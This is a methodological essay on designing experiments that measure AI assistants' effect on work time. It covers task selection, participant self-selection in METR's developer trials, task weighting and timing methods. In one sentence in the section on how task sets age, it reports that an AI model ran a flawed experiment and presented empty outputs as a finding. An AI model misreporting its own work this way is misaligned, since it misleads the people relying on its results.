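This trial also had self-selection, but only of the kind that limits how far the result applies. Sixteen well-paid experts brought short tasks from projects they knew very well. Becker and colleagues found that the slowdown was larger on the tasks developers knew best, and they warned against generalizing to new projects or unfamiliar code. One participant, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, agreed that selection effects played a part and limited the finding to "a selected kind of tasks".

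### The late-2025 trial

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools. Ten of the original 16 developers returned, and 47 new ones joined from a wider range of projects. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. The procedure was the same, with tasks listed before random assignment, but METR paid $50 an hour instead of $150. By then many developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which write and run code on their own for long stretches.

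| | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so the trial alone doesn't establish a speedup in either group. METR still thinks AI probably sped these developers up, and by more than the estimates show. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026), the team called the data an unreliable signal and announced a redesign.

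METR gives two main reasons for treating the estimates as a likely lower bound. A growing share of developers did not want to do half their work without AI, even for pay, so the trial was missing the people who expected the most from AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers who took part also said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take him 20.

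Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to the no-AI condition, and one finished none of them. Because this selection happens after assignment, it biases the comparison. It probably also understates the time saved, if the abandoned tasks were the ones that take longest by hand.

### How good is the case for a lower bound?

An invented example shows how withheld tasks shrink an estimate. Suppose 100 tasks each take an hour unaided. AI saves 10% of the time on half of them and 60% on the other half, so the true average saving is 35%. Participants hand in all of the 10% tasks but withhold half of the 60% ones. That leaves 50 tasks with a small gain and 25 with a large one:

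$$\frac{50 \times 10\% + 25 \times 60\%}{75} \approx 27\%$$

The study finds 27% when the truth is 35%, and recruiting more people would not close the gap. In general, if participants withhold a share $w$ of their work, measured by how long it takes unaided,

$$\text{true saving} = (1-w) \times \text{measured saving} + w \times \text{saving on the withheld work}.$$

METR knows how many developers withheld tasks but not how many tasks they withheld, and nobody timed those tasks. If, for example, the new developers had held back a fifth of their work and AI would have halved the time on it, their estimated time saving would rise from 4% to about 13%. METR thinks this selection affects only a minority of developers and tasks, which would limit the error.

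This assumes that people withhold the tasks on which AI helps most. If the participants in the example had misjudged and withheld half of the 10% tasks, the study would have found 43%, and METR's lower bound would be an upper bound. This is a reasonable worry, because developers in METR's own early-2025 trial misjudged AI's effect on their work by about 40 percentage points.

People can misjudge the size of the gain and still correctly predict which tasks gain more. METR's public data from late 2025 give some support for this. AI cut the time by roughly 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that it would save at least an hour, against 5% on the rest. However, the one-hour cut-off came from trying different values until the contrast was large, and the contrast has no uncertainty interval, so this is weak evidence at best.

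Office workers may be worse at judging how much AI helps with the small tasks that fill their day. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) compares one sample's predictions with the results of 1,001 American adults who did tasks with or without a chatbot, and concludes that people overestimate AI's benefits on simple tasks. A participant who keeps a two-line email out of the experiment because "AI does those instantly" may be withholding a task that AI barely helps with.

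A second difficulty is that the measured speedup depends on which tasks are counted. In a note on task substitution, METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who works eight hours a day and, before AI, writes four documents and four pieces of code, each taking an hour. AI halves the time for code but doesn't speed up documents. The old day's work now takes six hours, a productivity gain of 33%. But the engineer now writes eight pieces of code a day along with the four documents, which would have taken twelve hours without AI, a gain of 50%. If the engineer chooses tasks sensibly, the gain in the value of the work lies between 33% and 50%.

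Many of the withheld tasks are probably ones that people would do only with AI. The developer who avoided 20-hour tasks might never have spent 20 hours on them before AI existed. If so, finishing one in two hours does not save him 18 hours. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for a task that people do only because AI has made it quick. In an office, someone who used to skim the two reports that mattered might now have AI summarize every report that circulates. Including such tasks raises the measured time saving by more than it raises the value of the work.

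No one can say how much of the selection came from the pay cut, because the pay, the tools and most of the people all changed between the trials. METR attributes the selection mainly to developers' higher expectations of AI and partly to the lower rate. The small sample adds more doubt. When Lijo compared total hours instead of typical tasks, the returning developers' time saving went from 18% to 25%. He drew no further conclusion from nine returning developers and a selected set of tasks.

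METR is probably right that the estimates are too low, at least for the work developers were doing in late 2025. The evidence on how far they fall short is much weaker, and it does not show that they understate the gain in the value of the work.

### What carries over to office work

These were programming tasks, often hours long, in code that the participants knew well, so neither the slowdown nor the later speedup shows how much time an assistant saves on emails and summaries. When an agent works alone for half an hour, it is also hard to say how long the person spent on the task, a problem that hardly arises with a short email.

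The same selection mechanism applies to office work. If a firm asks staff to bring a week of their own emails and reports, and tells them that a coin flip will decide which ones they must do without AI, they will tend to leave out the reports they dread most. Clerks who use a chatbot once a week have less reason to refuse than programmers who use agents all day, so the problem is probably milder in most offices for now. It will grow as people get used to the tools.

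METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers and found that the median respondent would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. METR considers this weak evidence because it estimated salaries with an AI model and the answers varied enormously, with some people offering more than their whole estimated pay. Given that spread, a modest bonus for working without AI would recruit many people but leave out the heaviest users.

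### Where participants come from

Crowd platforms such as Prolific, which Noy and Zhang used, are quick and cheap, and they let the experimenter filter by job. Their participants are used to doing short online studies for money and are probably quicker than most people at following written instructions on a screen. Filters can also select for attitudes to AI. *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (2026), which studied whether AI makes people less likely to ask colleagues for help, admitted only knowledge workers who used AI at work at least a few times a week and did not distrust it. More than 70% of its 248 participants worked for organizations that encouraged AI use. The filter was reasonable for that study, but in a productivity experiment it would exclude people who have not yet made up their minds about the assistant.

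Some platforms also offer "representative" samples, like the one used in *The efficiency-gain illusion*. These samples match the population on a few traits, typically age, sex and ethnicity, but everyone in them has chosen to take part in online studies, and many may never write a business email.

Staff recruited from one employer already do the job being studied, with its usual customers and tedium. Managers can also ask a whole department to take part, which reduces self-selection, although staff may not feel free to refuse. The result describes that firm and the kind of people it hires, so it may not hold elsewhere.

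To get a wider mix of people, Cruces and colleagues recruited through three survey companies rather than within firms. Between September and November 2025, they recruited Argentines aged 25 to 45 who had at least a high school diploma and a personal computer. The platform randomly assigned the 1,795 people who qualified only after they had given consent and a few personal details. Of these, 1,174 finished the task, with nearly equal shares in the two groups, so people in the control group weren't leaving in large numbers for lack of AI.

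They also paid well for a session that took about 21 minutes. Participants could earn up to 25,000 pesos (about $18) in supermarket gift cards when the hourly minimum wage was 1,610 pesos. A third got the full amount, a third got half and a third got nothing, so the average payment was worth nearly eight hours at the minimum wage, on top of whatever the survey company gave them.

With this spread of people, Cruces and colleagues could measure how the assistant changed the gap between better-educated and less-educated participants, which would be hard to see among one firm's employees. The better-educated group scored 0.548 SD higher without the assistant and 0.139 SD higher with it, so the assistant closed about three quarters of the gap.

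The sample still does not represent Argentina's population or office workers. The computer requirement excluded more of the less-educated, who made up 520 of the 1,174 participants. About a fifth of them had no job. Between two thirds and three quarters of participants had used AI before, which means many were using a chatbot for nearly the first time, and results should differ for an employer whose staff use one daily. The experiment supports a claim about adults in that age range who join survey panels and own a computer, doing a business task that few of them do for a living.

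Experimenters often also recruit through their own contacts, as METR did for its survey. About 2% of the people METR emailed responded, compared with a far larger share of its own staff and their networks. Its staff also reported the smallest gains from AI of any group. METR suspects this is because they remembered its earlier finding that people overestimate how much AI helps them, so a sample of colleagues may reflect the experimenter's own views.

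| Source | Main advantage | Who is likely to be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd platform | Fast, cheap, easy to filter by job | People who never do online studies, including many senior staff |
| One employer's staff | Real jobs and real habits | Everyone the firm did not hire |
| General population sample | Wide range of education and skill | People without a computer or the patience for panels |
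| Personal networks | Easier to persuade for long or awkward studies | People who don't share the experimenter's circle or opinions |

If an employer is deciding whether to buy an AI assistant for its own staff, a sample of those staff is more useful than a larger sample from a recruitment platform.

### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest way to prevent participants from withholding tasks is to assign everyone the same ones, such as three emails and one report. METR lists fixed tasks among its options for future studies. They make the experiment less realistic, because the experimenter decides what counts as typical work, and a poor choice can bias the result as badly as the participants' own selection would have. Fixed tasks also don't help with people who refuse to take part at all.

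METR also lists the option of randomizing people instead of tasks. Participants then have no incentive to hold back particular tasks, but the design loses precision, and METR expects more people to refuse to take part.

Participants give up less when sessions are short, since working without AI for 20 minutes is a mild nuisance but doing so for half of a month's work can be a burden. Short sessions suit routine office tasks, since most of them are short, but they don't capture what people learn about the assistant over several weeks.

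Higher pay persuades some reluctant people to take part, but it is expensive. METR's early-2025 trial used about 490 hours of work from 16 people, which comes to roughly $74,000 at $150 an hour. If the 800 tasks in the later trial also averaged two hours, they would have cost about $240,000 at that rate and $80,000 at the later trial's rate of $50. Both groups should get the same rate. Participants might think it fair to pay a bonus only to the control group, but this would add a confound, because the bonus might make people work harder or more slowly.

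The wording of the invitation affects who signs up. "Help us measure how much time AI saves" will attract enthusiasts, along with a few skeptics who want to prove a point. "A study of how people do everyday office tasks" gives neither group a special reason to sign up. The consent form must still state plainly that some participants will work without AI. Some people will leave when they read this, but at that stage the experimenter can count them.

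Participants have to agree to work with or without AI before they are randomly assigned to a group, as they did in Argentina. They should not learn their group until the session starts. This doesn't make reluctant people more willing, and it may lose some who would happily have joined the AI group. Those losses affect both groups equally, so the comparison remains valid.

Recording refusals takes little effort, but experimenters often neglect it. They should note how many people received the invitation, how many opened it, and how many left after reading the AI rule. Asking everyone one or two questions before that point, such as their job and how often they use AI, provides some information about those who refuse. If participants bring their own work, they can list all of it first and then mark the tasks they won't do by hand. In the invented example, the experimenter would then know that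 a quarter of the work was missing. If the saving on that work lay anywhere between zero and 80%, the true average would lie between 20% and 40%. That range is wide, but reporting only 27% would hide the uncertainty.

The most informative remedy, and the hardest to afford, is to vary the pay at random and see whom the extra money brings in. Suppose an experimenter invites 1,000 people for $20 and another 1,000 for $40, and chance decides who gets which offer. At $20, 100 people accept, and the assistant saves them 20% of their time. At $40, 150 accept, and it saves them 24%. If everyone who would come for $20 would also come for $40, the 50 extra people must have saved

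$$\frac{150 \times 24\% - 100 \times 20\%}{50} = 32\%.$$

People who needed more money to take part gained more, so those who refused even $40 may well gain more still. METR's pay cut could not show this because METR did not randomize pay. The 32% estimate is also imprecise. If the two estimates behind it have standard errors of 6 and 5 points, its own standard error is about 19 points, so the method needs thousands of participants rather than hundreds. The extra money should be a flat fee for taking part. If it rewarded good work, the difference in pay would affect how people write as well as who takes part.

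If too many people refuse to work without AI whatever they are offered, the experimenter can give everyone an assistant and compare models instead. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot that randomly assigned participants to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants had eight hours to make the same piece of software run faster. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speedup of 1.8 times. Few people have a reason to turn down such a study, but it measures only the newer model's gain over the older one.

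## Choosing the tasks

When all participants do the same fixed tasks, the experimenter's choice of tasks can determine the result. An assistant that drafts well but searches badly will look excellent in a study made up of drafting tasks. The safest way to choose tasks is to base them on what the job involves, without considering what the assistant is good at.

### From a job to a list of tasks

The first step is to list what people do. O*NET, a US government database of the duties in each occupation, provides a rough first version. Official lists leave out work such as finding out who approved an invoice, which can take a clerk an afternoon, so it helps to have a dozen or so staff keep a diary for a week and to check their calendars and sent mail.

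The list then needs weights, and the weights should be hours, not how often each item comes up. Sixty two-minute emails take two hours, while a single report can take a whole day. If $w_i$ is the share of working time that task $i$ takes without the assistant, and $s_i$ is the share of that time the assistant saves, the saving on the whole job is

$$S = \sum_i w_i s_i.$$

The figures for this administrative job are invented.

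| Work | Share of the week | Time the assistant saves |
|---|---|---|
| Writing emails and letters | 25% | 40% |
| Summarizing documents | 10% | 50% |
| Looking things up in company files | 20% | 10% |
| Spreadsheet work | 15% | 20% |
| Meetings and phone calls | 30% | 0% |

The assistant saves 20% of the time spent on the whole job, but an experimenter who tests only one email and one summary, because they are well-defined tasks, will find a saving of 45%. Leaving out meetings is more defensible because they are hard to stage, but the experimenter should then report the result as a 29% saving on the 70% of the week that the experiment covers.

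The choice of tasks can greatly inflate the measured gain. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, a survey, reports average time savings of 1.9%, but 11.8% for problem-solving and data analysis and 9.8% for developing educational materials. A study limited to those two kinds of task could measure both correctly and still report nearly six times the survey's average.

Once the list has weights, the experimenter can draw tasks from it at random, with the chance of drawing each kind of work proportional to the hours it takes. The simple average over the drawn tasks then estimates the weighted saving without bias, but it can be far off if there are few tasks. In the invented job, a random draw of four tasks would typically miss the true 29% by 7 or 8 percentage points, and a draw of twelve by about 4. Recruiting more participants doesn't reduce this error, and the usual confidence interval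 leaves it out because it covers only chance differences in who took part. Taking at least one task of each kind and weighting the results afterwards removes the part of the error that comes from differences between kinds.

The experimenter should also choose the particular email or report at random. They can number last month's sent emails, use a random number to pick one, and remove the names. If managers choose the example, they will probably choose a clear one with a beginning and an end.

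Few studies choose tasks that represent the mix of work in an office job. For Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, Anson Ho picked three tasks that people at Epoch, a research group that studies trends in AI, had actually done, and acknowledged a heavy bias towards his own work. The tasks are realistic, but three tasks drawn mostly from one person's work can't represent office work in general. The registered plan for a 2026 trial at Ghent University, *The impact of generative AI on productivity in knowledge work*, gives everyone four short tasks, one each for writing, information synthesis, creativity and data interpretation. These cover more kinds of work than a writing test, but a plain average of the four results would treat creativity as a quarter of the job, which doesn't match most office jobs.

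Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue in *GDPx* that a test of the strongest models should cover the fields where AI will earn the most, and they leave out government, real estate and insurance. That makes sense for tracking the strongest models, but an insurance company that wants to know what an assistant would do for its claims department should choose tasks from that department's work, even if AI will earn less there.

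### Studies in which the task decided the answer

Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2026) report the best-known demonstration in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. They randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) to one of two tasks. After a baseline task without AI, they also randomly assigned each consultant to work without AI, with GPT-4 as it stood in April 2023, or with GPT-4 and a short guide to writing prompts.

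In the first task, 385 consultants invented a shoe for a neglected market and planned its launch in 18 steps, including listing ten ideas, dividing the market into segments and drafting a press release. In the second, 373 consultants received a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders, and had to tell the chief executive which brand had the most growth potential. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the right answer depended on details in the interviews.

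| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and prompt guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe launch: quality (out of 10) | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe launch: steps completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe launch: minutes to reach the last step | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Brand case: correct recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Brand case: minutes taken | 38 | 31 | 26 |

Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that the assistant improved everything they measured on the shoe launch. On the brand case it still saved time, but the share of correct answers fell by 19 percentage points on average. The abstract gives this as "19% less likely", but the relative drop is about 23%. The people with the prompt guide did worst, though the gap between the two AI groups could be chance.

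Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested both tasks on GPT-4 beforehand and revised them until it could do one but not the other, so its failure on the brand case was expected. The experiment usefully showed that consultants often failed to correct GPT-4's mistakes on that case, even though most could solve it alone. This result doesn't establish an overall gain for BCG, because nobody knows whether work like the brand case takes up 5% of a consultant's week or half of it, and the experiment used only one case to represent all such work.

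*Assessing Generative AI Value in a Public Sector Context* (Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller trial at the Central Bank of Ireland, which regulates the country's financial firms, that also found opposite effects on two tasks. The 143 staff answered questions about either an insurer's annual solvency report, about 100 pages long, or a large insurance dataset. The AI groups used web applications built on GPT-4o. Staff who worked on the report scored 2.21 out of 4 with the assistant and 1.89 without it, a gain of 17%, and reported taking 33 minutes instead of 50. On the dataset, the AI group scored 32.3 out of 40 and the control group 36.5, a drop of 12%, with no clear difference in time.

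The trial can't quite show that assistants help with documents and hurt with data, because staff chose which task to do. Fitzpatrick and colleagues let them choose to limit drop-out, and the data task attracted people with technical jobs. The 12% drop is therefore a fair estimate for staff who are already good with data, but a typical employee, who might have struggled with the dataset alone, could have gained. In the BCG experiment, people were assigned to tasks at random, which makes the comparison between tasks much more reliable. Fitzpatrick and colleagues say they would randomize people across tasks in future, with a larger sample.

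Klier and co-authors (2026) found a similar split among 128 knowledge workers. With the assistant, people were faster on all three tasks, but the quality of their work fell on the one that involved finding information. A study with only the other two tasks would have shown the gain in speed but missed the drop in quality.

### Properties that shift the result

AI assistants suit tasks whose instructions contain all the information needed, because the user can paste in the whole task. Much office work instead depends on facts scattered across inboxes, shared folders and colleagues' memories. In the Irish document task, the AI group did well on questions whose answer was in one section of the report, and worse on questions that required collecting information from throughout it.

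In *Measuring the Impact of AI on Information Worker Productivity*, Edelman, Ngwe and Peng describe two randomized trials with 310 participants and three kinds of task familiar to almost any office worker. Participants retrieved information scattered across files, emails and a calendar, caught up on an online meeting they had missed, and drafted marketing text. They answered multiple-choice questions about what they had found. Those with the AI tool were faster on average, even after accounting for accuracy and quality.

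These three tasks are among the closest matches to routine office work in any experiment. They are also tasks that Copilot, Microsoft's office assistant, is designed to do, and all three researchers worked at Microsoft. This doesn't make the comparison between the groups unfair, but because the seller chose the tasks, a buyer should check how much of the week its own staff spend catching up on missed meetings and looking for files.

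The same issue affects tests of AI working alone. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed three sets of professional tasks and judged them too well defined and self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could take over a job. The best model now scores 75.5% on one of the three, APEX-Agents, according to Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*. Results are very different on AA-Briefcase, a test with messier materials described in The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. Its projects draw on thousands of chat threads, emails, meeting transcripts and data files, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks. The two tests are scored differently, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

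An experimenter who adds company knowledge to a task must also decide whether the assistant can access it. If the travel policy is in a folder that only the human can open, the task will favor the control group. If the assistant can search the folder, the task may favor the AI group even more than a self-contained task would.

**At least one task should have an answer that someone can check**, such as the total of a column or the hotel limit in the travel policy. The brand case had a right answer, and the harm came to light only because of that. Graders who did not know the correct brand also scored the recommendations out of 10 for clarity and persuasiveness, giving the control group 5.9 and the two AI groups 6.9 and 7.3. People who used GPT-4 wrote more convincing recommendations even when they had picked the wrong brand. If the task had only been to write a persuasive recommendation, the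 results from the same 373 people would have shown a gain from AI and no harm.

Task length affects how much time an assistant saves, because people have to open it, explain what they want and read the reply however short the task is. Suppose these steps always take 2 minutes and the assistant cuts the rest of the work to a fifth of its usual time. A 30-minute report then takes 8 minutes, a saving of 73%, while a 3-minute email takes 2.6 minutes, a saving of 13%. Experiments tend to use tasks of 20 minutes or more because they are easier to time and worth paying people for, but much routine office work comes in pieces of a few minutes. Giving participants ten short emails to answer in a row, instead of one long one, makes them repeat these steps for each email, as they would at work.

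**Difficulty.** An easy task biases the result against the assistant because scores have more room to fall than to rise. The Irish data task was too easy for the people who chose it. On the baseline version, 49 of 67 got full marks. On the main task, the control group averaged 36.5 out of 40, so even a perfect assistant could have raised the average by only about 10%, while a bad one could have lowered it by much more.

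The easy baseline also lost most of its statistical value because it did not distinguish competent participants from excellent ones. Adding the baseline score and some background questions to the analysis raised the share of variation explained from 8% to 41% for the document task, but only from 14% to 19% for the data task.

Tasks can also be too hard. If nobody in either group finishes, the groups will look alike even if the assistant is useful.

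### Writing the materials

Each task needs instructions, the documents a person would have at work, and a clear statement of what to hand in. The last causes the most trouble. Two questions in the Irish document task were "Is the firm's organisational structure clearly documented?" and "Are roles and responsibilities clearly identified in the Board and sub-committees?" In the control group, 35% of answers to the first and 25% of answers to the second amounted to "yes" or "no". These answers scored 0 or 1 out of 4 because the marking scheme rewarded detail. Fewer than 5% of the AI group's answers were that short, since the assistant gives detail by default.

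If a fuller answer would have earned the terse writers 1.5 more points, the wording lowered the control group's score on the first of those questions by about half a point. The gap between the groups over the whole task was 0.32. The other questions dilute the effect, but some of the 17% gain in quality probably came from better guesses about what the graders wanted. Fitzpatrick and colleagues largely agree and plan to tell participants that a good answer includes supporting detail.

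Real documents usually need editing before strangers can work with them. For the brand case, the researchers adapted and anonymized an existing business case of the type BCG uses in job interviews. In the Irish trial, everyone received definitions of the insurance terms so that staff from other departments could take part. Such additions make the task fairer to outsiders but a little less like the job, where workers don't get a list of definitions.

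### Piloting and realism ratings

A pilot, or trial run, with a few people who will not be in the main experiment should show whether they understand the instructions, how long the work takes and how widely the scores spread. Ten people are enough to catch a serious problem, such as a task that is too easy. If 73% of staff get full marks, as on the Irish baseline, at least half of a pilot group of ten will do so about 97 times in 100.

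The experimenter should also run the assistant alone on every task during the pilot, and decide beforehand how the results will be used. Fixing an ambiguous instruction is fine, but dropping a task because the assistant did it badly or perfectly makes the remaining tasks less representative of the job. Dell'Acqua and colleagues sorted their tasks by what GPT-4 could do, which was legitimate because they wanted to compare its strengths and weaknesses and said so. Anyone estimating an average gain has to keep the tasks the assistant does very well or very badly.

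To support their claim that the tasks were realistic, Dell'Acqua and colleagues surveyed 11 of BCG's managing directors and partners, who confirmed that the tasks drew on skills that matter for hiring, performance and promotion at the firm. An executive at a large footwear company also checked that the shoe task followed the real path from idea to launch. These checks are better than most studies manage, but very senior people no longer do this work, and a task, like a job-interview case, can test the right skills without resembling everyday work.

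The people who do the work are better judges than the experimenter of whether a task is realistic. Two questions are enough, "How similar is this to work you do?" on a scale from 1 to 7, and "How many times in the past month did you do something like it?" The second is more useful because its answer is factual. Ideally, participants read a short description of each task and answer before they learn their group, since enjoying the chatbot may affect their opinion of the task. Collecting answers this early also lets the experimenter fairly compare the two groups among only those who do such work every week, to see whether the time saving holds for them.

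### How a task set ages

The 2023 experiment with BCG consultants used tasks on either side of GPT-4's limits, and those limits have since moved. Epoch AI now tests models on its own staff's work and grades the results as it would an employee's. Its October 2026 round gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average, and a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

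The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that called for judgment. In one case, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment with a limit on answer length so tight that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then reported the blanks as a finding about the models it was testing.

In the next round, three weeks later, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. But Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, 17 points above its predecessor's score in October, if the two rounds are comparable. Two Claude models also matched a paid contractor at analyzing a data center.

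Research planning and graphic design are harder than most routine office work, so AI should be able to do routine tasks acceptably sooner. Hong and colleagues have already removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* page lists filling in online forms, updating customer records and organizing a calendar among the model's abilities. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, OpenAI reports that the model scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

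For tasks like these, the measured difference between people with and without an assistant now mostly reflects how long the work takes by hand and how soon the AI group thinks to hand it over to the assistant.

The pace of AI progress is hard to plan for. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and data analysis, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, and in November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2. If an experiment takes a year from pilot to publication, its tasks may well become much easier for AI in that time.

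The list of tasks also goes out of date, because an assistant changes how people spend their time. In the invented job above, 100 hours of work take 80 once everyone has the assistant. Emails fall from 25 of the 100 hours to 15 of the 80, or 19%. An experimenter who collects diaries at that point and uses them as weights will put the overall saving at 16% instead of 20%, because the work that the assistant speeds up most now takes a smaller share of the time. To correct this, the experimenter can convert the diary hours back into unaided hours by dividing the hours for each task by $1 - s_i$, where $s_i$ is the saving the experiment measured for that task. Fifteen hours of email at a 40% saving become 25 again. Work that people took on only because the assistant made it quicker needs separate treatment, since nobody would have spent the unaided hours on it.

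Publishing the materials makes the tasks outdated sooner. Hong and colleagues mention that developers sometimes train models to do well on a particular test, and a task that has been on the web for a year may have entered the training data by accident. Keeping an unpublished second version of each task, with different names and figures, guards against this.

A practical compromise is to keep two or three tasks the same in every round, so that the results are comparable, and to draw the rest from a fresh list each time. The write-up should give the result for each task separately, along with the exact model and the month. A reader whose staff spend twice as much time on spreadsheets can then reweight the results, and a reader two years later can discard the tasks that AI has taken over.

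## Measuring time

An assistant changes what people do during a task as well as how long they take. People working without one read the instructions, think and type, while people with one may paste in instructions they have only partly read, wait for a draft, then read and correct it. Some timing methods count all of this time and others only a small part, so two methods can give very different estimates of the time saved on the same work.

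### When the clock starts and stops

A sensible rule is to count all the working time an employer would pay for whenever the task comes up. That includes reading the instructions, writing prompts, waiting for output, checking it and fixing it. It excludes creating an account and watching a tutorial, which people do once.

Timing should start when the instructions appear on the screen. Suppose participants take 5 minutes to read the instructions, then 20 minutes to write without the assistant or 10 minutes with it. The measured saving is 40% if timing includes the reading and 50% if it starts at the first keystroke. If the AI group skims the instructions in one minute because the assistant will process them anyway, the saving rises to 56%, but timing from the first keystroke would still show 50%.

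Leaving out waiting and checking overstates the time an assistant saves. In the METR trial where AI made experienced developers 19% slower, Becker and colleagues labelled screen recordings of the work. When AI was allowed, the developers spent about 4% of their time waiting for it and 9% reviewing and cleaning up its output. If those recordings are typical, excluding both from the timing would have shown the tasks taking about 4% longer instead of 19%.

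The measured time includes fact-checking only if participants do it. Noy told MIT News that the speed gains from ChatGPT would be smaller in real jobs, partly because people need to spend time fact-checking. The tasks in his experiment gave participants little to check. A task with a price or a date that could be wrong gives them a reason to check, so the measured time includes that work.

Experimenters can stop the clock when the participant hands in the work or when someone accepts it. In *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?*, Stewart, Anise and colleagues (2026) stopped it at acceptance. They work for Figma, a design-software company, and tested its AI tool on 50 product designers and 50 product managers, who each made three changes to a mock social media app. A moderator stopped the timer only after confirming that the design matched a reference picture. This prevents people from looking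 fast by handing in unfinished work, but the moderators also helped with technical problems and could see who was using the AI tool. If they helped one group more or judged its work more leniently, that would have changed its times.

Becker and colleagues asked developers how long they worked before a colleague's review and how long they spent on changes afterwards. The time spent on changes averaged 15 minutes with AI and 9 without, a difference that could be due to chance. For a short email, it is better to stop timing when the participant first submits it, provided that graders then judge its quality, because poor work takes up someone's time later.

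### Self-reports, page timers and typing

Noy and Zhang timed the same writing in several ways. On the unaided first task, participants reported taking 30 minutes on average. The page timer, which ran until they submitted, showed 26. Snapshots of the text, saved every minute, indicated only 14 minutes of active typing.

Without an assistant, participants averaged 26 minutes on the page timer but only 14 minutes of typing. They spent the other 12 minutes reading, thinking and perhaps taking breaks, so typing time misses nearly half the total time. It misses even more when people paste in a draft. For example, a hypothetical participant might spend 4 minutes reading the instructions, 5 minutes getting a draft from a chatbot in another window, 1 minute pasting it in, 3 minutes reading it through and 2 minutes changing it. The page timer would record 15 minutes, a saving of 42% on the 26-minute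 average. The typing measure would record 3 minutes, a saving of 79% on the 14-minute average, because it leaves out the time spent reading and getting the draft.

The same limitation applies to Noy and Zhang's evidence on editing. They found that people were active for only 3.3 minutes after pasting. This is good evidence that people changed little, but weaker evidence that they checked little, because someone who read the draft carefully and left it alone would appear inactive.

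Self-reported times were 15% longer than those recorded by the page timer. If both groups overstate their times by the same percentage, the percentage saving is still right, but the number of minutes saved is too high. People also tend to round to the nearest five minutes, which matters little for a report that takes half an hour but makes self-reports nearly useless for an email that takes three minutes.

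Asking participants how long a task took is much more reliable than asking how much time AI saved. Developers in METR's study misjudged the time saved by about 40 percentage points, but the task times they reported were accurate on average. On the tasks with screen recordings, Becker and colleagues found a slowdown of 24% using the reported times and 25% using the length of the recordings. Individual reports could still be well off, and a gap of more than 20% between reported time and recording length was one reason they excluded some recordings from their analysis of how developers spent their time.

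For short office tasks done online, the page timer is the best main measure, but it keeps running when a participant is interrupted. If interruptions are equally common in both groups, they add noise and slightly shrink the measured percentage of time saved. Asking participants afterwards whether they were interrupted is an easy check.

### Screen recordings and software logs

A screen recording can show whether someone spent a minute with no logged activity reading or doing something else. Becker and colleagues had people who could program label 143 hours of video at a resolution of about ten seconds, using 27 kinds of activity such as writing code or waiting for AI. The labellers started with the shortest videos, so the results overrepresent short tasks. Excluding recordings with cheating, technical faults or mismatched times left 74 of the original 128.

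Screen recording also intrudes on workers' privacy, because an office worker's screen can show customers' names, colleagues' salaries and private messages. METR promised the developers in its study that no human outside the organization would see the videos, and warned that it might analyze them with private language models. An employer recording its own staff would find it harder to reassure them, since the person watching might also decide on their promotion.

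People may work differently when they know someone could watch. One of METR's developers admitted to spending time on Twitter while the AI generated code, and a more self-conscious person might have sat and waited. The developers said that the recording and note-taking didn't affect them much, but this was a self-report from people who had agreed to be recorded.

Software logs are less intrusive if they cover only the study's own page. In Ju and Aral's *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2026), participants did all their work on a platform that stored every keystroke, message and edit with a timestamp. Such logs can record when someone leaves the page, but not what they do elsewhere.

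Many logging tools stop the clock after a period without activity. *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026) used a 15-minute cut-off to estimate that 13 scientists spent 46 hours and 33 minutes writing a climate report with an AI tool. According to the paper, this figure may include some idle time and miss work done elsewhere, such as proofreading offline. A 15-minute cut-off works for weeks of writing but is far too long for timing an email.

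People with an assistant spend more of their time reading and waiting, so a short idle cut-off, such as two minutes, would remove more minutes from the AI group and overstate the time saved. It's better to report the full page time as the main result, with the trimmed time beside it.

### How pay changes the pace

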